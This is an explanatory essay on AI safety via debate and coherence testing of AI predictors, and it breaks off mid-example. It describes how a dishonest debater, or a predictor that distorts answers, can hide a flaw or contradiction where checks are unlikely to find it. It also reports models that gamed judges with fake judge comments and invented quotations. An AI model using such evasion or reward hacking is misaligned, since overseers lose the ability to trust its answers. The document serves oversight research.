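# Obfuscated arguments and inconsistency that is expensive to locate

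## What are debate, predictors and coherence tests?

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is true, and finding the bad step takes too much work even for someone who knows the conclusion is false. Researchers ran into the problem while studying debate, a way of supervising AI systems in which two systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A similar problem may arise with a predictor, an AI system that answers each question with a probability and does nothing else. In a coherence test, a tester asks a predictor many related questions and checks whether the answers are consistent, but this catches a contradiction only if the tester asks the right questions.

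### The debate game

People can supervise an AI system fairly easily when they can tell its good answers from its bad ones, but they struggle when an answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system point out the flaw. Since the objection might itself be flawed, the first system gets to reply, and the two take turns until a person can see which system is right.

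In the simplest form of debate, two debaters see the same question and each gives an answer. Neither has to defend a false answer, and both may give the same one. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Training rewards winning, and afterwards the system can answer questions without debating. Irving and colleagues hoped that well-trained debaters would both end up telling the truth, because they expected lying to be harder in this game than refuting a lie, but they said that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

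In one example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the average temperatures. Each debater chooses the point that most damages the other's case, so the debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments.

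Counting prime numbers, another of their examples, shows how little the judge has to check. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when in fact there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes it, so Alice has to split her count between the two halves of the range. She says there are 4 in 1–8, which is right, and 3 in 9–16, which is one too many. Bob picks 9–16. Alice splits her count again, giving 1 in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16, and Bob picks 13–16. She gives 1 in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16, and Bob picks 15–16. Alice now has to say which of the two numbers is prime, and she says 15. The judge divides 15 by 3 and Bob wins. The judge has only had to do some addition and check one number. A range of 16 numbers takes four splits, and a range of about a million would take twenty.

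Irving and colleagues also proved more generally that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick computations can get correct answers to any question in a class called PSPACE, which includes questions about perfect play in any competitive game of limited length. Without the debate, the same judge could only handle questions whose answers come with a short proof. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. This matters because Bob, in the prime game, has to know at every division which half contains the false count. If he knew only that the total was wrong, he would have to guess, and one wrong guess would lose him the game. Barnes and Christiano later found, in *Debate update*, that a dishonest debater can often put an honest one in that position on purpose, and the name "obfuscated argument" comes from this tactic.

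The 2018 paper included one small experiment, with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Irving and colleagues then had two search programs choose three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, even though they counted a picture as a success only when the program arguing for the true digit could win against all nine false digits.

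That figure depended on a rule that the liar must name the false digit at the start. When the liar could switch to any other wrong digit during the game, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time. Barnes and Christiano built a stronger version of the same rule into their own debates. They saved a copy of a debater when it made a statement and let the opponent question the copy later. The copy couldn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute, so a dishonest debater had to settle every detail of its story in advance or give answers that didn't match.

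### Predictors and the rules that link their answers

A tester can do much the same to a predictor by asking about different parts of one story in separate sessions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a query, made up of a statement and a context, and estimates the probability that the statement is true in that context. The system keeps no memory between queries.

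Some queries are linked, meaning that their correct probabilities constrain one another. For a town with a river and a bridge, let A be "the river floods this spring" and B be "the bridge closes this spring". Whatever the correct probabilities are, they must satisfy a few rules.

| Rule | What it requires | With the river and the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a flood has probability 0.6, no flood has 0.4 |
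| Product rule | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Implication | If one statement implies another, it cannot be more probable | "Flood and closure" cannot be more probable than "closure" |
| Total probability | P(B) = P(A) × P(B given A) + P(not A) × P(B given not A) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34 |

The last rule follows from the first two. The sum rule applies to any two statements that cannot both be true, not just a statement and its negation. Their probabilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten such rules in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

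Now suppose that a tester asks three questions in three separate sessions and gets these answers:

- P(A) = 0.6, the probability of a flood
- P(B given A) = 0.5, the probability that the bridge closes if there is a flood
- P(A and B) = 0.4, the probability of both

The product rule requires the third answer to be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the river floods in 60 of 100 possible springs and the bridge closes in half of those 60, then both happen in 30 springs, not 40. A predictor is coherent if a single probability distribution could give all its answers, so these three answers are incoherent.

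At least one of the answers must be wrong, but the tester can't tell which from this test. The tester could restore the product rule by lowering the third answer to 0.3, raising the first to 0.8, or raising the second to about 0.67. Any two of the three answers are compatible, so a tester who stopped after two questions would have found nothing wrong.

The classical reason for caring about coherence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that if a person's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees that person a loss, and that no set of bets does so if the prices obey the rules.

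Suppose someone agrees to trade at the prices set by the predictor's river answers. A bookmaker sells that person a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if there is both a flood and a closure. The bookmaker then buys half a ticket on a flood for 30 cents, which pays 50 cents if the river floods. The bookmaker also buys a ticket for 50 cents that pays $1 if the bridge closes, with a refund if there is no flood. Whatever happens to the river and the bridge, the bookmaker ends up exactly 10 cents ahead, which is the gap between 0.4 and 0.3 on a $1 ticket.

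A tester can use the size of the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence, even though a predictor doesn't bet and a person with incoherent beliefs can decline to. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat a model's probabilities as prices and compute the largest profit that a trader could be sure of for each dollar staked. They show that this profit equals the smallest adjustment that would make the whole set of answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one answer. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges for a stock's return, and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. The parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. Raising each part by a third of that gap, about 0.011, and lowering the combined figure by the same amount makes the answers coherent.

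### Why test a predictor this way?

One practical reason is that a coherence test does not require anyone to know the right answer. Paleka and colleagues wanted to evaluate forecasts of events years away, whose outcomes nobody can look up yet, and they published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. If a model gives a probability of 0.5 to one candidate winning an election and 0.7 to anyone else winning it, the tester can see before the election that the model has made a mistake.

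The other reason concerns honesty. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that this would be worrying if the system had its own goals. For example, a predictor that aims at long-run accuracy might improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable. To do so, it could distort some of its answers, so that they differ from what an honest predictor with the same evidence would say.

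A predictor can easily shade one answer, but that answer is linked to others. Suppose the honest probability of the bridge closing is 0.34, as in the table, and the predictor gives 0.10 so that the town will put off repairs. If it still gives 0.6 for a flood, 0.5 for a closure after a flood and 0.1 for a closure without one, the total probability rule immediately shows the inconsistency. The predictor could fix this by lowering the probability of a closure after a flood to 0.1. But that number is tied to others, such as how high the water gets in a typical flood and how high it must be before the authorities shut the bridge, and those are linked to further answers. Unless the predictor adjusts every linked answer, the shaded answers will be inconsistent with the honest ones somewhere.

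Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rely on something like this in their safety argument for Scientist AI, a proposed predictor without goals. It would be trained to approximate the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would assign given a fixed set of data. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and that a rationale that only appears to support its conclusion must break the consistency rules somewhere.

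A predictor can be coherent and still be wrong. Error is the distance between an answer and the truth, while incoherence is inconsistency among the answers. A predictor that gave 0.1 for the flood, 0.2 for a closure after a flood and 0.02 for both would satisfy the product rule exactly, even if the town floods nine springs out of ten. Andrews and Sarkar offer a more extreme case, a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150% and who is coherent on any set of questions. An honest predictor can also be wrong because its evidence is thin or misleading, and its mistakes may be coherent too.

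The true probabilities obey all the rules, so a set of answers that breaks a rule must contain at least one error, and a large violation means a large error somewhere. But answers with only a small violation, or none, can still contain large errors.

A model's probabilities can be coherent and still inaccurate. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven current models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities needed to recalculate it with the total probability rule. Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points when the probability is near 50%. The answers of the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, differed on average by 0.08 from the recalculated ones and by 0.34 from the truth. Within every model, though, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, so incoherence is a useful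 warning sign.

Andrews and Sarkar found a similar pattern across fifteen models that forecast stock returns. The guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, while the models' accuracy scores were close together. The more coherent models were generally more accurate, but making a forecaster more coherent does not necessarily make it better. When Paleka and colleagues corrected a model's forecasts to satisfy some of their rules, the corrected forecasts were no more accurate and did no better on other rules.

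A predictor that slanted one answer and adjusted every linked answer to match would pass every coherence test. Only a comparison with the facts could reveal the slant, and for many important questions the facts become known too late. People who use coherence tests hope that adjusting every linked answer is very hard, and that a slanted answer will leave a contradiction.

A predictor can contradict itself without getting caught, however. Andrews and Sarkar note that their measure never falls as a tester adds events, so a test on a few queries may find no incoherence in a predictor that has plenty of it elsewhere. The number of places to look also grows quickly. A thousand statements make 499,500 pairs, and the product rule applies to every pair. Suppose that a predictor slightly distorts one answer, adjusts the related answers that a tester would be likely to check, and leaves the contradiction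 far from them. Anyone who asked the right three questions would see it, but finding those questions may take more work than the tester can do.

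## How can an argument be wrong when almost every step is right?

Some arguments still hold when a few of their steps are wrong. If a hundred independent witnesses say that a man was in London, and two of them are lying, he was still in London. Other arguments fail if any step is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a claim counts as established when most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. A debater says that 50 out of 99 do. If one of those 50 doesn't, the majority is reversed, so an opponent has to check all 50.

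When an argument is this fragile, the share of true steps is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is true. An opponent who knows which step is false can point to it, as Bob did in the game about prime numbers. But when Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people, they found that a debater can be sure an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is.

### Physics puzzles and lay judges

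Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. People who knew physics stood in for very capable AI systems, and the judges knew little physics. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but catch people out. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.)

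The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the bar that high because they wanted honesty to have a clear advantage, not a small statistical edge. Their first judges were crowd workers, who tended to rush. But the debates still didn't work reliably when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. For later debates, Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test and at least one easy physics problem wrong. That gave them attentive judges who couldn't solve the puzzles on their own.

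### The tricks that new rules could stop

Whenever a dishonest debater found a trick, the team looked for a rule to stop it. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters steered the discussion away from the weak part of their case by pretending not to understand a question or by asking a new one. So the team structured the debates into rounds, in which both debaters made two to four short claims and objected to each other's. One disputed claim became the subject of the next round. By the last round the dispute was about something small, and whoever won that round won the debate.

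Short claims created a new problem because they are often ambiguous. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water than before, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the step being challenged.

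Cross-examination dealt with this by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. The honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, then attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the copy says no, or the claim that the displacement increases if it says yes. A copy that answers at random will contradict itself when the honest debater repeats the question. Nobody can copy a person, so the human debaters had to approximate this. For example, when an answer surprised the other debater, they could go back to the point where the term first came up and replay the debate from there.

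A dishonest debater could also stall by returning to the same pointless question every time. To prevent this, Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. Barnes explained in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan that an honest debater who knows where the flaw is can give up points several times, reach the flaw, win, and regain those points. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument keeps losing points without finding a flaw.

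Another rule dealt with exaggerated probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they had given to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, exaggerating gains about 0.02 points over the honest answer 98 times out of 100 and loses about 5.3 points the other two times, so the honest answer does better on average.

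Most of these rules are much less helpful to an honest debater who can't tell which part of the other side's case is weak.

### The trick that remained

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. Barnes believed that without friction both must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But there was also a plausible argument that one would squirt farther. By Bernoulli's principle, fluid that flows faster has lower pressure. This suggested that the pressure would be higher in one pipe than in the other, and higher pressure should make water squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

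Under the rules at the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues realised that a dishonest debater could exploit this with any large, slightly flawed argument that neither side understood well. By December 2020, as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and they had no fix.

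Their recipe starts with an answer that the debater has to defend, true or not. The debater picks a related claim that an honest person might make and that is strong enough to support the answer. The claim should be probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it. Whichever of these the opponent attacks, the debater defends in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is usually defending something true.

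Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge can't tell a sound argument from one with a flaw that nobody has managed to find. If the judge stopped trusting both, a dishonest debater could defeat any long honest argument by insisting that it has a flaw somewhere.

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is right | The conclusion is wrong |
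| How fragile it is | A few false steps would ruin it | A few false steps do ruin it |
| Size | Too large to search at random | Too large to search at random |
| What the opponent says | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" | "There is a flaw, but I can't find it" |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is always true | It is almost always true |

The judge doesn't know what the debaters know, and the rest looks almost the same in both columns. For the problem to arise, the honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that a flaw in the honest argument would have been easy to find. Otherwise, the opponent's failure to find one would count in the argument's favour.

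### A number that must have a factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two very large primes. Showing that it isn't prime is easy, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Barnes and Christiano use it to illustrate how two debaters can both know that a claim is false but be unable to find the false step.

Imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says that it does, applies a test that detects non-prime numbers, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the dishonest debater picks a number X below the square root and makes two claims:

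- RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. Exactly one is false, but if X is chosen well, both debaters will think the factor is equally likely to be in either range. An honest debater who could reliably tell which range it was in could find the factor by repeatedly splitting the range. Because the honest debater can't tell, they have to guess at each split. After 20 splits, the chance that the debate is still about a range containing the factor is about one in a million.

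(In Barnes and Christiano's own version, the second claim covers every number above X. The limit at the square root is needed because one of the two factors is below the square root and the other is above it. Without the limit, the honest debater could always name a false claim, whatever X was.)

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake too hard to find. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each dispute ends with a small claim that one debater calls true and the other calls probably true. That claim is always true in the honest proof, and it is false in the dishonest argument only in the very rare case where the debate has reached the factor.

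### One false claim in a million

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from formal logic in which we can count the false steps exactly. The statement "A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false.

Let F be the false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. The debater picks a statement A that, as far as anyone in the debate can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. F follows from the two claims "A" and "A implies F", and exactly one of them is false. If A is true, "A implies F" is false because F is false. If A is false, "A implies F" is true.

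After that, the debater needs a slightly different method, because the claim under attack, X, may be true. The debater picks a new 50% statement, B, and supports X with "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X".

- If X is true, both of the new claims are true.
- If X is false and B is true, "B implies X" is false and the other claim is true.
- If X and B are both false, "B implies X" is true and the other claim is false.

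So a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true claim and one false one. The simpler pair "B" and "B implies X" would be worse for the dishonest debater, because B could be false even when X was true, adding false claims that an opponent might find.

After two rounds of splitting, F depends on four claims. The debater has split "A" using B, and "A implies F" using C, another 50% statement. The table shows which of the four claims is false in each case.

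| Case | The one false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After d rounds, the bottom of the tree has 2^d claims, called leaves, so 20 rounds produce 1,048,576 leaves. If the added statements are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, every leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Any particular leaf is then true with probability 1 − 1/1,048,576, or about 99.9999%.

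A debate follows only one path down this tree. The dishonest debater therefore has to think of only 20 statements, while the honest debater has to pick the right branch 20 times in a row. A debater who guesses will do that about once in a million debates. Even one who picks the right branch 90% of the time will reach the false leaf in only 12% of debates, and would have to be right about 97% of the time to have an even chance. Whenever the debate ends at a true leaf, the judge correctly finds it true and awards the win to the dishonest debater.

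Real subjects don't come with a ready set of independent 50% statements, but estimates can create a similar problem. Barnes and colleagues consider debaters who can count things exactly in small ranges but have to estimate in large ones. Suppose both debaters know the exact number of primes in some huge range, and the dishonest one gives a total that is 8 too high, splitting the excess between the two halves of the range. Neither debater can estimate well enough to tell which half is off, so the honest debater has to guess which one to dispute, and each guess leaves about half of the remaining excess outside the disputed range. After three splits, the excess in the disputed range is one on average. After thirteen, it is about 0.001 on average, and by the time the range is small enough to count, the dishonest debater's number for it is almost certainly right.

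### What limited debaters can prove

Irving and colleagues' proof about PSPACE covers questions whose full argument has exponentially many steps. A problem described by 100 symbols could require 2^100 steps, or about a million trillion trillion. Debaters with unlimited computing power can still lead the judge to a step that is false.

With cross-examination, such debaters can go further and handle a class of questions called NEXP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long but whose steps are each easy to check. Ordinary debate has trouble when even one stage of the argument is too long to describe. Suppose the debaters disagree about a computation whose memory would fill more pages than the judge can read. A dishonest debater can give a vague description of the memory halfway through the computation and fill in convenient details later. With cross-examination, the honest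 debater can ask a saved copy of the dishonest debater for single digits of the memory and hold the dishonest debater to those answers.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, as real ones do, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA (Merlin–Arthur). For these conclusions, a prover called Merlin can write out an argument of manageable length, and a checker called Arthur, who may use random numbers, can verify it. Researchers had hoped that debate would let people rely on arguments far too long for anyone to write down, but this result removes that advantage. If the debaters can write out the whole argument, they can do so without a debate, and a model trained to imitate a human checker can look at every step.

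A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested something similar, in which each debater would first write out a complete argument in language the judge could understand, and the other would then quote contradictory or unsupported passages. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. That could still be useful, since an AI system may be able to write out an argument that is too long for a person to check.

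Barnes and Christiano doubted that this would be enough, because arguments that short, or that tolerant of errors, can't justify many important decisions. An expert can often be 90% sure of something without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The expert relies on specialised concepts, and may trust them because they have worked in many past cases. AI systems that learn from large amounts of data may have a lot of this kind of knowledge.

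A debate can also go wrong because the judge has limited patience, even when the debaters know everything. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied a simple model in which each turn reveals one true fact. The judge draws perfect conclusions from the facts but can take in only a fixed number of them. They proved that the truth wins if the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, because the honest debater can then reveal all of them alone. They also noted that debaters in this model may have reason to confuse the judge, or to stall to avoid losing.

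A dishonest debater can stall, for example, when the question is whether an odd number of 100 tossed coins landed heads. Until the judge has seen every coin, both answers are equally likely. If each debater has 60 turns, the honest one can reveal 60 coins, and the dishonest one can use 60 turns to state true facts about something else. The judge still gives each answer a 50% chance when the debate ends, so the debaters tie and the model picks an answer at random. The honest debater has nothing to refute, because the dishonest one has told no lies about the coins.

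### Would an obfuscated argument look suspicious?

Honest arguments can also be long and collapse if a single step is false, so telling judges to distrust all such arguments would make them distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano published two partial honest arguments for comparison, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. The disagreements about individual claims were also small. The widest was between roughly 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

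The argument about RSA-2048 does look suspicious. The honest debater can explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than finding the factors of a 617-digit number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is some evidence that it has none, whereas a failure to find the factors is no evidence that they don't exist. So Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, and were more worried about their physics arguments, which give no such obvious reason for suspicion. They also noted that people have sometimes believed incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

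Another reader proposed that the honest debater should switch to debating whether the opponent's argument is of this deceptive kind. According to the reply, this was the obvious next step but probably wouldn't always work. An experienced physicist may sense that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and that another is cleaner, but be unable to justify this to a layperson. The honest debater's suspicion of an argument also doesn't help unless the debater can show the judge the reason for it. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look a bit fishy, since arguments about energy are usually simpler, but that Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like.

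The proposal should therefore work when the honest debater has a reason that the judge can check, as with RSA-2048. The new debate has the same problem as the old one when the reason is an intuition that comes from experience.

### How strong is the human evidence?

There isn't much evidence that dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano published three examples, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, but they didn't report how often dishonest debaters won with them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. In a 2021 interview, Barnes said that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at writing them with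 practice.

The logic example proves that an argument can have a million leaves with only one false, and that a debater who can't tell true branches from false ones will almost never find the false one. It doesn't show that debaters can make such arguments about ordinary subjects; the evidence for that is the judgement of a few people who tried it with physics puzzles. AI systems might be much better than people at making these arguments, or at spotting the flaws in them.

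*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a larger study with human debaters, didn't find the problem. The debaters, mostly student debaters from New York University, argued about science fiction stories they could read in full. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, and were right 74% of the time when they instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

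Michael and colleagues say that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their debates. They found that in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Only 4% of these debates were hard for an attentive judge to follow.

But these debates gave a dishonest debater few chances to hide a flaw. A lie about a story usually conflicts with some passage, which an honest debater who has read the story can find and quote. On average, the debaters needed to show the judge only 3.5% of the text. Barnes and Christiano had chosen tricky questions that no single quotation could settle. Michael and colleagues mention this difference and add that their dishonest debaters may not have found the best strategies. Their result is good evidence that debate helps when the facts are all in one short text, but weak evidence about long chains of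 reasoning.

### What have debates between AI systems shown?

Early experiments with AI debaters used the same kind of reading task. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that debates raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were also more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win.

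More recent work has moved on to mathematics, logic and code. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI system and found that debate helped only judges above a certain level of ability.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest training experiment. Google DeepMind researchers trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, for instance by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

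Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that argued against each solution. The share of correct answers peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and it stayed high as training continued. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic also found ways to fool the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic often made up quotations or accused the solver of misreading the question. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account for general readers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a critic that wrote in capitals about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They worry that the word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

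In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment with easier problems. The solver again became more accurate, but Kenton and colleagues note that the critic exploited the judge with spurious criticisms. In the longer debates, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and incorrect in its last, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

This kind of persuasion can sway people too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon or fallacies. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already changed at least one AI judge's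 verdict, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

A critic that invents a flaw wins because the judge believes something false. With an obfuscated argument, the judge can examine a step carefully, assess it correctly, and still pick the wrong side. Better judges would therefore help with invented flaws but do little about obfuscation.

The mathematics experiments also gave debaters little opportunity to obfuscate, because the solver had to present a complete solution short enough for the judge to read, and nobody could keep splitting a disputed step into new claims. None of these studies reports how often a debater won because the opponent knew an argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Their results, good or bad, are therefore no evidence of whether the problem has gone away or whether AI debaters have learned to exploit it.

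*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists obfuscated arguments among the unsolved problems of debate. In October 2026 Li and colleagues called them a major obstacle, although a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, avoids them for some kinds of argument.

An obfuscated argument is dangerous only when the debaters can't locate its flaw, so to measure obfuscation, researchers would need arguments whose flaws they can locate but the debaters can't. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) offers a partial start, with sets of worked solutions to hard problems in which experts have marked the errors. Researchers can use them to check whether a debater has found a real flaw or has only persuaded the judge that one exists. But experts found these errors, so a capable debater may be able to find them too.

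## How does a hidden flaw in an argument become a hidden contradiction in a predictor?

A debater with an obfuscated argument makes many claims, and an opponent looks for the false one. A predictor gives only a probability for each question, with no argument, so we have to look for the counterpart of a false claim in how its probabilities fit together.

### Translating an argument into probabilities

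Suppose a conclusion holds only if all of its 1,048,576 steps are true, and at most one step can be false, as in the logic tree that Barnes and Christiano described. A debater defending the conclusion has to call every step true. An honest predictor may be sure that the conclusion is false but have no idea which step is false. It can then give each step a probability of 1 − 1/1,048,576, or about 99.9999%. Because at most one step can be false, the probability that some step is false is the sum of these small doubts, which is 100%. The predictor is therefore coherent when it also says that the conclusion is false.

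Suppose a predictor gives the same answers about the steps but puts the conclusion at 90%. These answers are incoherent, because the doubts about the steps together rule out 90%. A tester who asks about the conclusion and a dozen steps won't notice, because the predictor puts each of those steps at 99.9999%, which looks like excellent support.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic in a debate where an estimator assigns probabilities to a prover's claims. If one of q claims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 1/q chance of being false. The estimator's job is much like a predictor's, which suggests the following translation.

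| In a debate | With a predictor |
|---|---|
| A claim | A query |
| A debater calls the claim true | The predictor gives a probability near 1 |
| A step from several claims to the one they support | A rule that links several answers |
| A false step | A broken rule |
| A judge checks one step | A tester checks one rule |
| An opponent chooses which claim to dispute | No counterpart |

The analogy between a debate and a predictor is inexact. The judge in a debate compares the last claim with the facts, so a debater loses if that claim is false, but a predictor's false answer creates a contradiction only if the predictor hasn't adjusted every linked answer to match.

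If the predictor leaves some linked answers honest, the contradiction is between those answers and the distorted ones. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) relies on this to catch an estimator that lies about the main claim. As the debate moves down through the subclaims, the estimator either starts telling the truth or reaches a claim whose truth the human judge knows, and its estimates become inconsistent there.

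### Has anyone published this comparison?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their debate protocol lacks the Bayesian structure of the Scientist AI proposal, and they hope someone will combine the two. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an estimator that judges how probable they are. The paper compares this to pairing an untrusted prover with a trusted verifier, and cites prover-estimator debate as an example. The generator is allowed to produce misleading arguments because the estimator judges them. The paper doesn't discuss whether the estimator's own answers could hide a contradiction.

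Bengio and colleagues say that a chain of probabilities can't be "plausible at each step and yet harmful in its conclusion for free", because the training objective penalises the inconsistency. This leaves open how small the inconsistency at each step could be.

No published work appears to apply obfuscated arguments to a predictor's own answers. The following example is therefore an original illustration, and its numbers are calculated, not experimental results.

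### A harm with a million routes

Suppose the harm is a city-wide blackout next year. Engineers sort the ways it could happen with twenty two-way questions about the first blackout of the year, such as whether it began at a power station or in the network, and whether it happened in winter or summer. Each question splits every group in two, so the answers form a tree with 2^20, or 1,048,576, routes at the bottom. The routes are mutually exclusive because the first blackout has only one answer to each question.

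The tree has 1,048,575 junctions, the points where a group splits. At each one, the group's probability should equal the sum of its two halves' probabilities. For example, if the probability of a blackout that begins at a power station is 3% and the probability of one that begins in the network is 2%, the probability of a blackout should be 5%. A tester can ask 2,097,151 questions in all, one for each junction and one for each route.

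The predictor assigns a blackout a probability of 1%, but its answers for the routes to a blackout add up to 5%. Suppose 5% is the honest figure and the predictor has distorted its top-level answer.

Somewhere between the top and the bottom, the rule must fail. Call the gap at a junction the sum of its two halves minus the answer for the whole group. When we add up the gaps at all the junctions, every answer between the top and the routes appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels out. What remains is

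total of all gaps = sum of the routes − answer at the top = 5% − 1% = 4 percentage points.

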